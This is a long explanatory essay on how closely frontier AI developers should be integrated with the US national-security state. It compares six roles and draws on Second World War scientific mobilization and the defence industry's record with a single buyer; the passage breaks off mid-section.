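# What role frontier AI developers should play in national security

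## The possible roles, from independent company to state project

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They sell mostly to businesses and the public, but in July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) gave each of the four a contract worth up to $200 million (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Armed forces and intelligence agencies want these models because a system that can summarize a company's contracts can also sort intelligence reports or search software for weaknesses. Governments also fear what a hostile state could do with one. People disagree about how closely developers and the state should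 be integrated. State integration is the degree to which a government decides, owns, sees or directs what a developer does.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later retraining. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Fixed thresholds become outdated in this industry, so the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year.

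### What a developer controls

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and help determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it to remove behaviours the developer trained into it. Developers of the leading closed models therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model's output. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This gives even a company that wants nothing to do with weapons a reason for closer ties with the government.

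Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent, and many add separate filters that block such exchanges. Military work is full of requests that look alarming out of context, so an armed force may want a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" from records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A model's refusal is a technical setting that whoever holds the weights can change, whereas people decide whether a company refuses to sell or an engineer refuses to work on a project.

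Monitoring can catch misuse that the model fails to refuse. The developer scans records of how customers use the model, investigates suspicious patterns and can close an account. This works only if the developer receives the records.

Developers often cannot see how their models are used in government work. A classified network is a government computer system for secret information, usually cut off from the internet and from the vendor. A model used there runs as a copy inside the government's system, where the company's ordinary monitoring stops. The company's engineers can work on that system only with a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check and which lets a person see secrets up to a certain level. Even then, officials give each person only the information their task requires. The companies have an interest in easing these barriers. *AI Behind Closed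 Doors* (2025) lists a proposal from Anthropic for faster clearances and one from Chris Lehane of OpenAI for national-security models that would learn from classified data.

Much military use happens outside classified networks, though. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, handles unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that its models are authorized at Impact Level 5, the highest level for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. One use is filling in travel forms, so a headline about the military using a chatbot could refer to that or to intelligence analysis on a secret network.

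### Six roles in order of state integration

The role with the least state control is that of an independent company under ordinary law. It chooses its customers and answers to the state as other firms do. In California, for example, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer may redact parts of its published documents to protect national security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

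A partner in pre-release testing lets government agencies examine a model before the public gets it. In the United States, developers work mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none, because testers learn little about whether a model can help with a cyberattack if it refuses to. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both continue on updated terms.

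President Trump added a further channel in June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't require developers to get a licence or ask permission, so they still decide whether to release a model. It is harder to know how voluntary this feels to companies. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

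A supplier with its own usage restrictions sells to the armed forces or intelligence agencies under contracts that limit how they can use its models. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. How well such limits work depends on how well the developer can detect breaches. On a classified network, it has to rely on the customer's word, its own staff with security clearances, or the model refusing prohibited tasks.

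A defence contractor on the buyer's terms gives up the restricted supplier's limits on use. Its contract typically includes an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose. Since no valid contract could authorize illegal acts, the two roles differ only over legal uses that the developer objects to. How much that matters depends on how well the law covers what AI makes newly possible. The contractor remains a private firm and can leave when the contract ends, though leaving gets harder if the state has become its main customer.

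In a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, the state owns the site, the equipment and usually the results, while a company or university employs the staff and manages the work. The US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia operate this way. An AI version would keep researchers on a private payroll while the state owned the model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related arrangement, a US-led partnership with allied countries that would get the most advanced chips first and could eventually absorb the private developers. The expected benefits are better protection against spies and higher safety standards. The drawbacks listed in the paper are more bureaucracy and a drop from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one.

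Full state integration would be a nationalized project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three ways a US national project could begin: the government takes over existing developers, builds its own project, or forms a partnership with industry that may tighten later. Supporters of nationalization agree on little else. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants to take the technology away from oligarchs. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether nationalization should happen, but suggests ways to make it less dangerous if it does. These include a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to block the training of a new model, and a protected channel through which staff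 can object anonymously via a surrogate. Inside a single state project, there may be little ability to refuse beyond such a channel.

The table compares the six roles on four questions.

| Role | Who decides how the model is used? | Who owns it? | Who may see the work? | Who may refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent company under ordinary law | The company and its customers, within the law | The company | Company staff; regulators and the public see what the law requires | The company may turn away any customer, including the state |
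| Partner in pre-release testing | The company and its customers | The company | Company staff, plus government testers before release | The company may decline testing, at some political cost |
| Supplier with its own usage restrictions | The government, inside the contract's limits | The company; the government buys access | On classified work, cleared people on both sides | The company, for the uses its contract forbids |
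| Defence contractor on the buyer's terms | The government, within the law | Usually the company; the state may own what it paid to develop | Cleared people whose task requires it | The company, before signing or at renewal |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The government | The government | Cleared staff and government overseers | The contractor may give up the contract; staff may resign |
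| Nationalized project | The government | The government | Whomever the government clears | Individual staff, by objecting or resigning |

Real arrangements may not fit this order, because columns such as ownership and control can vary separately. The government could own part of a company without controlling it. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government may take direct stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), and a minority shareholder does not normally decide what the product is for. The government could also direct companies it does not own. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and direct the supply of essential materials. In theory, a president could use it to claim so much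 computing power that no private firm could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work without Congress or the courts.

A company can also hold several roles at once. In December 2026 the leading US developers are ordinary companies to most of their customers and testing partners to the Commerce Department. In their military work, OpenAI, Google and xAI are contractors on the buyer's terms, or close to it, because the Pentagon insists on being able to use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other vendors, according to an official (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal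 appeals court upheld the designation that month (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*), but Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No US frontier developer is a government laboratory or a nationalized project.

### What each kind of evidence can show

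People who argue over the right role draw on history, documents, surveys, mathematics and moral principle, often in the same paragraph, though these support quite different kinds of claims.

Historical cases show that something can happen and, where the records are good, how it happened. The wartime mobilization of 1940 to 1945 shows that the US government can organize civilian scientists on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence about what would happen now, because there are few comparable cases and no way to test how the war would have gone without the mobilization. Expectations also depend on which cases are chosen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as possible models for a national AI project. Both reached their goals, and someone who started with failed state projects would expect something different. The same paper lists a review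 of past nationalizations among the research still to be done.

Contracts, statutes and court rulings give the exact terms that the parties accepted or a judge imposed, so they are the best evidence of who holds a right to refuse. They are poor evidence of how the parties behave, especially on a classified network, and the public ones are an unrepresentative sample. The Intercept had to sue to get the records of the four developers' military work used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), and governments rarely release everything in a lawsuit.

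A survey measures what its respondents thought at the time, and their answers depend partly on how the questions were worded. It can test a claim like "most engineers object to military work" if the respondents resemble engineers in general, which is doubtful when people with strong feelings are more likely to reply. It is much weaker evidence of how many would resign, because it is easier to threaten to leave a well-paid job than to do it.

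A formal model is a simplified mathematical description of a situation, for example two laboratories racing to finish first, each choosing how much to spend on safety. Researchers can use it to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them the conclusion depends on. This can be valuable because intuitions about races are often wrong. Other evidence is needed to find out whether real companies or governments behave like those in the model.

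Arguments of principle rest on claims such as "elected officials should control the use of force" or "nobody should have to help with killing they think wrong". Any conclusion about what developers should do needs at least one such claim, because facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen. Suppose it were certain that a developer loses all sight of its model on a classified network. From that fact, someone who holds elected officials responsible for military conduct could conclude that the government must do the monitoring, while someone who thinks a maker stays responsible for what it makes could conclude that the company should stay off such networks. Principles alone are not enough either. Two people can agree that elected officials should control the use of force and still disagree about whether a company may refuse a contract, because one expects a refusal to make the government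 reconsider and the other expects the government to buy from a less careful supplier.

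## How the United States mobilized scientists in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the US government used two approaches to get civilian scientists to work on weapons. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) bought research from universities and companies, which stayed independent. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in government-owned factories and laboratories run by an Army general. The OSRD is the closer match for today's AI developers, because it dealt with organisations that had their own work to return to. People looking for a wartime model usually pick the Manhattan Project, though. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, suspect that many of them know little about the OSRD, which managed the early atomic research along with dozens of other programs.

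### How the OSRD bought research

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Vannevar Bush and a small group of other science administrators took President Roosevelt a plan to put civilian researchers to work on military problems. Bush, who led the group, was an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body. Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee that month. A year later he placed it inside a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush in charge. The new agency could also pay for development and medical research, and Congress gave it a budget.

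Washington had little experience of paying outsiders for research, except in agriculture. The committee could have hired scientists into government laboratories, but it chose to contract the work out, and its staff had to invent most of the terms. As Gross and Sampat reconstruct it, a weapons project usually went like this:

1. A section of civilian specialists, working with military officers, drafted a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration.
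2. The committee voted on proposals at its weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision.
3. The OSRD sent the contractor a letter of intent. Work almost always started then, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.
4. The contract obliged the university or firm to study the problem and report its findings by a set date. The researchers chose the method.
5. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work was going well.

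The OSRD's contracts resembled grants because they paid institutions to work on a problem. They reimbursed research expenses and also overhead, meaning shared costs such as buildings and administration. Repaying overhead was new, and it made war work easier for institutions to accept because they would otherwise have covered those costs themselves.

Patents caused more trouble. The first contracts let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, and several firms refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost, often in fields where they had spent their own money for years, and the government could have shut a firm out of its own invention and licensed a competitor. After long negotiations, the committee offered terms that gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a permanent free licence to make and use the invention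 for military and national defence purposes. The committee had wanted a licence for all government uses but failed to get it.

The original clause remained in use in medical research and where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, as at the big university laboratories. The atomic contracts at first used the terms that favoured contractors. When a bomb started to look possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the patents for the government, and every contractor agreed to the change.

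This is probably the best wartime precedent for a company refusing the Pentagon's contract terms today. Firms refused a clause in 1940, and the government rewrote it because it needed the firms. But the negotiations that Gross and Sampat describe were about property, not about how the armed forces would use the results, which was the subject of Anthropic's restrictions.

### Who did the work, and how free they were to refuse

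One of the committee's first jobs was to survey university laboratories, and it favoured contractors that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Much of the research took place in universities' own buildings, sometimes in the investigator's own laboratory, to avoid disrupting the universities, according to *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021). This worked well for problems that could be divided. For example, chemists in many places could each test a few malaria drugs. Radar was harder to divide because every component affected the others, so the OSRD brought physicists and engineers from around the country to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which grew to nearly 4,000 people.

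By the end, the OSRD had spent $536 million across more than 2,500 contracts. MIT received 23% of the money and the California Institute of Technology 17%, while the ten largest industrial contractors together received 12.5%. Senator Harley Kilgore, one of Bush's main critics, objected that the agency was neglecting much of the country's scientific talent. Kilgore and other liberals also argued that taxpayers would pay twice for inventions, once for the research and again through monopoly prices. Bush thought that insisting on government ownership would drive away the firms he needed.

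Companies could take part on looser terms. Many drug firms in the malaria program shared data on their compounds in confidence without signing a formal contract. In the penicillin program, firms that were initially reluctant put their own money into production, while the government passed information between them, helped them get equipment and negotiated waivers from antitrust scrutiny. It is harder to judge how freely individuals took part. The OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' staff, so a young physicist who turned down war research may have risked being drafted.

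Bush mobilized scientists quickly by relying on a small circle of trusted people. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011), a study of Bush and the OSRD, traces the failure of civilian oversight to the same approach. It also describes his disappointment at that failure and at the uncontrolled growth of the partnership between science and the state.

### The lasting effect on invention

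Supporters of close ties between science and the state often mention the civilian benefits of war research. The most careful estimate of those benefits is Gross and Sampat's "America, Jump-Started" (*American Economic Review*, December 2023). It matches archival records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts to the complete US patent record. The contracts produced about 7,900 inventions and more than 3,100 patents.

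They group patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one place, such as electronics in a single county. For each cluster, they calculate the share of wartime patents that the OSRD funded. They then compare patenting before and after the war in clusters with high and low shares.

The OSRD deliberately chose strong places, which would probably have produced more patents anyway, so the method subtracts the gap that existed before the war. Suppose a county the OSRD chose filed 100 electronics patents a year before the war and another county filed 60, and both numbers were steady. If the gap is still 40 in 1970, the estimated effect of the OSRD is zero. If the gap is 100, the estimated effect is the extra 60 patents a year. The real estimates are proportional and use many clusters. The method assumes that patenting in the places the OSRD chose and in other places would have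 moved in parallel without the OSRD. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an interview with the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, Gross said that the places with more existing expertise had been more inventive before the war but had not been on a different trend.

A doubling of the OSRD's share in a cluster, say from 5% to 10%, was associated with about 30% more patents by 1970. *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a summary of the July 2023 version by the think tank ITIF, also reports that a doubling was associated with more than twice as many jobs in high-tech manufacturing in 1980. The figure for jobs was much smaller in an earlier version, where a doubling of OSRD patents was associated with 60 to 65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s, according to NBER's *World War II R&D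 Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). The two versions don't measure quite the same thing, but a difference this large is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Patenting in the favoured clusters surged during the war, fell back to its old level when the contracts ended, and then began a long climb. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, annual patenting roughly doubled near the end of the war, dropped, and then grew for decades, while patenting in the state's other counties stayed fairly flat. Most of the growth came in places that already patented heavily, so the war strengthened existing clusters and widened the gap between regions.

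The main weakness of the evidence is that military spending after 1945 may explain part of the OSRD's apparent effect, if the Cold War military kept spending in the same places. Gross and Sampat treat this as an open question. They also think the war probably ended some lines of research, a loss nobody can measure because the inventions were never made. The evidence is also harder to apply to AI developers. Microwave radar was a young field with little capacity in 1940, and federal money built much of it. Frontier AI already has laboratories, staff and investors, so a military program would be more likely to divert people from other work than to create a new industry.

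### The Manhattan Project as a state enterprise

The atomic bomb began as OSRD research. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and from 1940 Bush's committee paid universities to study nuclear fission. The OSRD wrote over 100 contracts for this work, worth $19 million in total.

The atomic project became much larger once it needed factories. By May 1942 there were four candidate methods for producing the explosive material, and nobody could tell which would work, so Bush's advisers recommended pursuing all four at once. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the project because it now required major construction, and partly because the armed forces could keep it secret. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling,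 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes how scientists went from dominating the effort to supporting it. In May 1943 the OSRD handed over its remaining atomic contracts.

The government put more than $2 billion into the project, about a hundred times what the OSRD had spent on fission. Most of the money went to industrial plants. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Nuclear Secrecy, a historian's blog, puts that at 63% of the total. At its peak in 1944 the project had around 125,000 workers, most of whom were building or running plants.

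The state owned the plants but did not run them all itself. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and private firms operated the factories. Groves particularly wanted the chemical company du Pont to produce plutonium. Its managers told him that mass production by 1945 was possible only under the best of circumstances, and unlikely. He appealed to patriotism and to the president's personal backing. Crawford Greenewalt, a du Pont manager who later became the company's president, remembered it becoming "a question of patriotic duty", in an account that the Nuclear Museum quotes.

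Du Pont was still sensitive about accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the company agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, offered all its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Groves called the dollar a legal formality. He recalled in his memoir that auditors asked for 33 cents of it back because the contract had ended early (the blog Isegoria reproduces the passage as *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*).

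Du Pont kept its promise to leave for only a few years. General Electric took over the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and du Pont went back to making chemicals. Then the government needed a plant for the hydrogen bomb, and du Pont took the job, again for a fee of one dollar, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported. The company could afford to work without profit because it had a large business elsewhere.

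### What the scientists could influence

Scientists strongly influenced whether the United States tried to build an atomic bomb. Szilard helped draft Einstein's letter. When Bush's committee disagreed about the military value of fission, a panel of outside physicists recommended a much bigger effort. Scientists also kept work going on rival production methods. They had far less influence on what the government did with the finished weapon, and that influence depended heavily on which of them took part in the discussions.

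In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, relied on an advisory group called the Interim Committee. Bush was a member, and so were two university presidents who had helped to found the wartime research effort. A scientific panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised the committee. Over lunch on 31 May they discussed demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it on a target. The objections were that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

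A group at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. James Franck, a German émigré physicist, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would make an arms race inevitable, and that international control was the only way to stop one. The scientific panel replied that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

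Szilard tried again in July with a petition to President Truman, which about 70 of the Chicago scientists signed. The signers asked him not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels, and Truman had not seen it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Scientists disagreed among themselves about whether to demonstrate the bomb, and several of the most senior in the country heard the case for a demonstration and rejected it. The Chicago group had a serious argument and a way to deliver it, since Arthur Compton, who ran their laboratory, also sat on the scientific panel, but nobody was obliged to do more than listen. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares today's AI researchers with atomic scientists who saw the dangers and "felt impotent". That description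 fits Chicago in 1945 quite well, but it fits 1939 badly, when some of the same people were pressing a hesitant president to start an atomic program.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left. He was the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience before the end of the war. Security officers suspected him of spying and told him not to explain his reasons to his colleagues.

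His departure had no visible effect on the work. More importantly, few people followed him. The race with Germany had been the main argument for the project, but Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that the Allies did not find this out until 1944. By then the factories were running and the Allies were still fighting Japan.

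### The fight over civilian control

The Army still controlled the atomic bomb project when the war ended, and Congress had to decide who would run it next. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a new atomic agency. Bush supported the bill, but many of the project's younger scientists opposed it and could say so now that the bomb was public knowledge. They formed associations at the main sites, went to Washington and lobbied for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon.

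McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The armed forces got a liaison committee, a concession to senators who wanted the military to have more influence. The Army kept control of the atomic program until the commission took over in January 1947.

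The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy, but it remained in the hands of the state. The act made the government the owner of all fissile material and the plants that produced it, and it imposed strict secrecy on the field. Private companies could not own a nuclear reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Weapons work also continued under the civilian commission, which hired du Pont to build the hydrogen bomb plant.

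The scientists who had failed inside the secret project succeeded a few months later by addressing Congress and the public, a sequence relevant to AI. They had more to offer legislators, who knew almost nothing about the subject, than they had to offer Groves.

### Does the analogy with AI hold?

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI assume that conditions now are enough like those of the 1940s. The most obvious difference is the declared war. More than 10 million Americans were conscripted, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives at the front. But the declaration of war mattered less than it might seem, because the mobilization started 18 months before the United States entered the war. By October 1941 the OSRD's research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists. What changed after Pearl Harbor was mostly the funding, as spending rose from $6.2 million in the first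 year to $142.5 million in the year from July 1942. An expected threat was enough to recruit the physicists, but they broadly agreed about who the enemy was and that they were late. AI researchers have no such agreement about China, or about whether their own technology is the greater danger.

The OSRD also had in effect one customer, the military, which could help set priorities and order its own units to use the results. Frontier AI developers have many customers besides the armed forces, even after the Pentagon contracts of July 2025. Those other customers protect a company that wants to refuse military work, but they also mean that the military cannot decide what the next model is for.

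Du Pont could treat making plutonium for the atomic bomb as a patriotic duty because the bomb had no commercial version to sell. But insurance companies and intelligence agencies can use the same language model, so a state that took over its weights would also take over a civilian service. Penicillin is a closer wartime parallel because both soldiers and civilians needed it. The government left production to private firms, which succeeded in raising monthly output from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

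The bomb project and the war both had clear end points. Scientists could put their careers on hold, and du Pont could promise to leave, because everyone expected the emergency to end. AI has no single event like the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, to show that the technology has been achieved. Developers release better models every few months, and governments expect to need each new one, so emergency powers over the industry would have no natural end date. Bush, who had gained more than anyone from the wartime system, warned in 1945 against carrying its methods into peacetime.

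Money may be the biggest difference between the 1940s and now. The OSRD spent between ten and a hundred times what the whole federal government had previously invested in research, and the Manhattan Project built plants that no company would have paid for. Private investors have already built the equivalent plants for AI. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* gives the example of xAI, whose data centres around Memphis need power on the scale of gigawatts. The federal Genesis Mission, a 2025 plan to combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies, drew comparisons with the 1940s. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post rejects them because the state owned the Manhattan Project and is now a "mere tenant". That overstates the change a little, since the state can still use its legal powers over companies. But to own the leading AI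 systems it would have to buy or seize them, and seizing them might scare off the investors who pay for the next ones.

The American bomb project also had fewer rivals than frontier AI developers have now. It had no competitor inside the United States. Abroad, Germany was far behind, and Britain had handed over the lead because it lacked the resources for a full program while fighting for survival. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, after hearing from industrialists, put the American lead over the Soviet Union at three to ten years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Frontier AI has several American developers, along with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek that publish their model weights. Nationalizing one American company would leave the others running, and merging all the American companies would still leave the Chinese ones.

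These differences make the Manhattan Project a poor guide to what a state AI project would achieve. They matter less for the OSRD as a model for contracts, because a government can pay full costs, specify the problem but leave the method to the researchers, and keep agreements short without being at war or being the only buyer. The patent dispute also remains relevant, as evidence that a government under great pressure can accept a supplier's objection and still get its weapons. But the supplier has to object early, while the government still needs it and before the work has moved to a state-owned site.

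The expectation that participants would leave defence work once the fighting ended was the part of the wartime bargain that held up worst. Universities mostly got their professors back, and the OSRD closed down after the war, but Gross and Sampat found that Western Electric and General Electric, two of the OSRD's largest industrial contractors, were still among the top defence research contractors 25 years later.

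## What the defence industry's record shows about firms that sell to one buyer

Western Electric and General Electric could stay in defence research for decades without depending on it, because both had large civilian businesses. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, has no comparable civilian business and sells most of what it makes to the US government. This dependence affects its prices, its freedom to refuse work and how it handles dangers in its own products. For AI developers, this record mainly shows what could happen to a contractor that works on the buyer's terms if its military sales grew large enough.

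### One buyer and two ways to set a price

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The Pentagon writes the requirements for a new fighter aircraft before any firm builds one, and American firms need government permission to sell the aircraft to anyone else. Major programs take years to go from requirements to production, so a company that loses a competition may have nothing for its designers to do until the next one. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives this as one reason losing bidders leave the market.

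The type of contract determines who pays when the work costs more than expected. Suppose both sides expect a new radar to cost $100 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company loses $22 million if the real cost is $130 million, and earns $18 million if it is $90 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon repays the company's costs and adds a fee, say $8 million. If the radar costs $130 million, the Pentagon pays $138 million and the company still earns its fee. Du Pont's plutonium contract was an extreme case of cost-plus, with a fee of one dollar.

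Fixed-price contracts give a company a strong reason to cut costs, while cost-plus contracts make it easier to change a project when something unexpected comes up. The choice also affects who pays for safety work that the requirements leave out. An extra month of testing comes out of the company's profit under a fixed-price contract, but under a cost-plus contract the buyer can pay for it if its officials agree it is necessary. A developer selling access to a finished AI model at a set price has to pay for its own testing, though it can spread the cost over all its customers.

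Entering this market is expensive. The Heritage Foundation (2022) lists the billions of dollars needed for a submarine shipyard, very high compliance costs and the expertise needed to deal with the contracting bureaucracy. According to the Pentagon's report, casting and forging businesses see the military's accounting and cybersecurity rules as extra, unreimbursed costs. The number of small businesses in the defence industry fell by more than 40% in a decade, even as the Pentagon's spending with them reached a record.

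These investments also make it harder for a firm to leave the defence market. A secure building, staff with clearances and an accounting department set up for federal auditors are worth much less when selling to civilian customers. A software company can close a small cleared team fairly cheaply, but a company with 50,000 people working that way would have to rebuild most of its business to leave.

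### What happened when the suppliers merged

The Pentagon's budget shrank after the Cold War, and its suppliers had few other customers. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, invited industry executives to a dinner, known in the industry as "the last supper", and urged them to merge their companies. *State of Competition* says that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5. Between 1990 and 2020 the number of American suppliers fell from 13 to 3 for tactical missiles, from 8 to 2 for surface ships and from 3 to 1 for tracked combat vehicles.

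The dinner's importance is disputed. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that the usual story puts too much blame on particular Pentagon decisions and ignores other trends that mattered at least as much. The Pentagon's figures fit that view fairly well. Mergers and acquisitions averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defence budgets were falling, against $4.5 billion during the nine years of growth after September 2001. When a single buyer cuts its spending, its suppliers merge or leave, whether or not the buyer encourages them to.

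The best evidence on how the mergers affected contracts comes from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020). The study used records of 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 product markets such as guided missiles or medical services. It measured concentration in each market with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 0.10, and if two of them merge, it rises to 0.12.

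Concentration can also rise for reasons that affect contracts directly, for example when one firm invents something better and the government stops asking for other bids. Carril and Duggan therefore looked only at the increase in concentration that four big mergers would cause, calculated from each firm's market share beforehand. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, which merged in 1995, had 22% and 5% of the guided missile market, so their merger raised concentration there noticeably. In weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 21% and Lockheed almost nothing, so the merger changed concentration very little. Comparing markets like these over time shows the effect of the merger itself. As a check, Carril and Duggan ran the same test on a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that regulators blocked, and found no similar effect.

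A merger of two firms, each with 10% of the market, raised the share of spending awarded without competition or after a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also moved about 5 points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which leave the government with more of the risk. That is a large shift, since cost-plus contracts made up only 15% of spending, but this second result is somewhat less robust.

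Costs did not visibly rise, though. Spending fell in the markets most affected by the mergers, and among 194 major weapons programs, those run by merged companies did no worse than the others. Carril and Duggan think the government's power as the main buyer held prices down, since a contractor that overcharges today risks losing the next program. They could not observe quality, or unit prices in most of their data, so contractors may have cut back on field testing instead of raising prices. That gap is important for AI because a buyer would see much the same invoice for a model that had been tested less.

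### Letting companies propose the product

The prime contractors had also become less inventive. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of their patents declined relative to the rest of the private sector as they consolidated, even though their profits and assets grew. The Air Force responded by changing how it asks for ideas.

The Air Force's research program for small businesses had always published narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran Open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal, and the program ranked applicants by score and gave awards to those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were probably very similar, so later differences between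 them are a good measure of the award's effect. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program.

Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, from an average of around 17%. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a Conventional award, on one of the narrow topics, raised only the chance of winning further awards from the same program, which Howell and colleagues regard as a form of lock-in.

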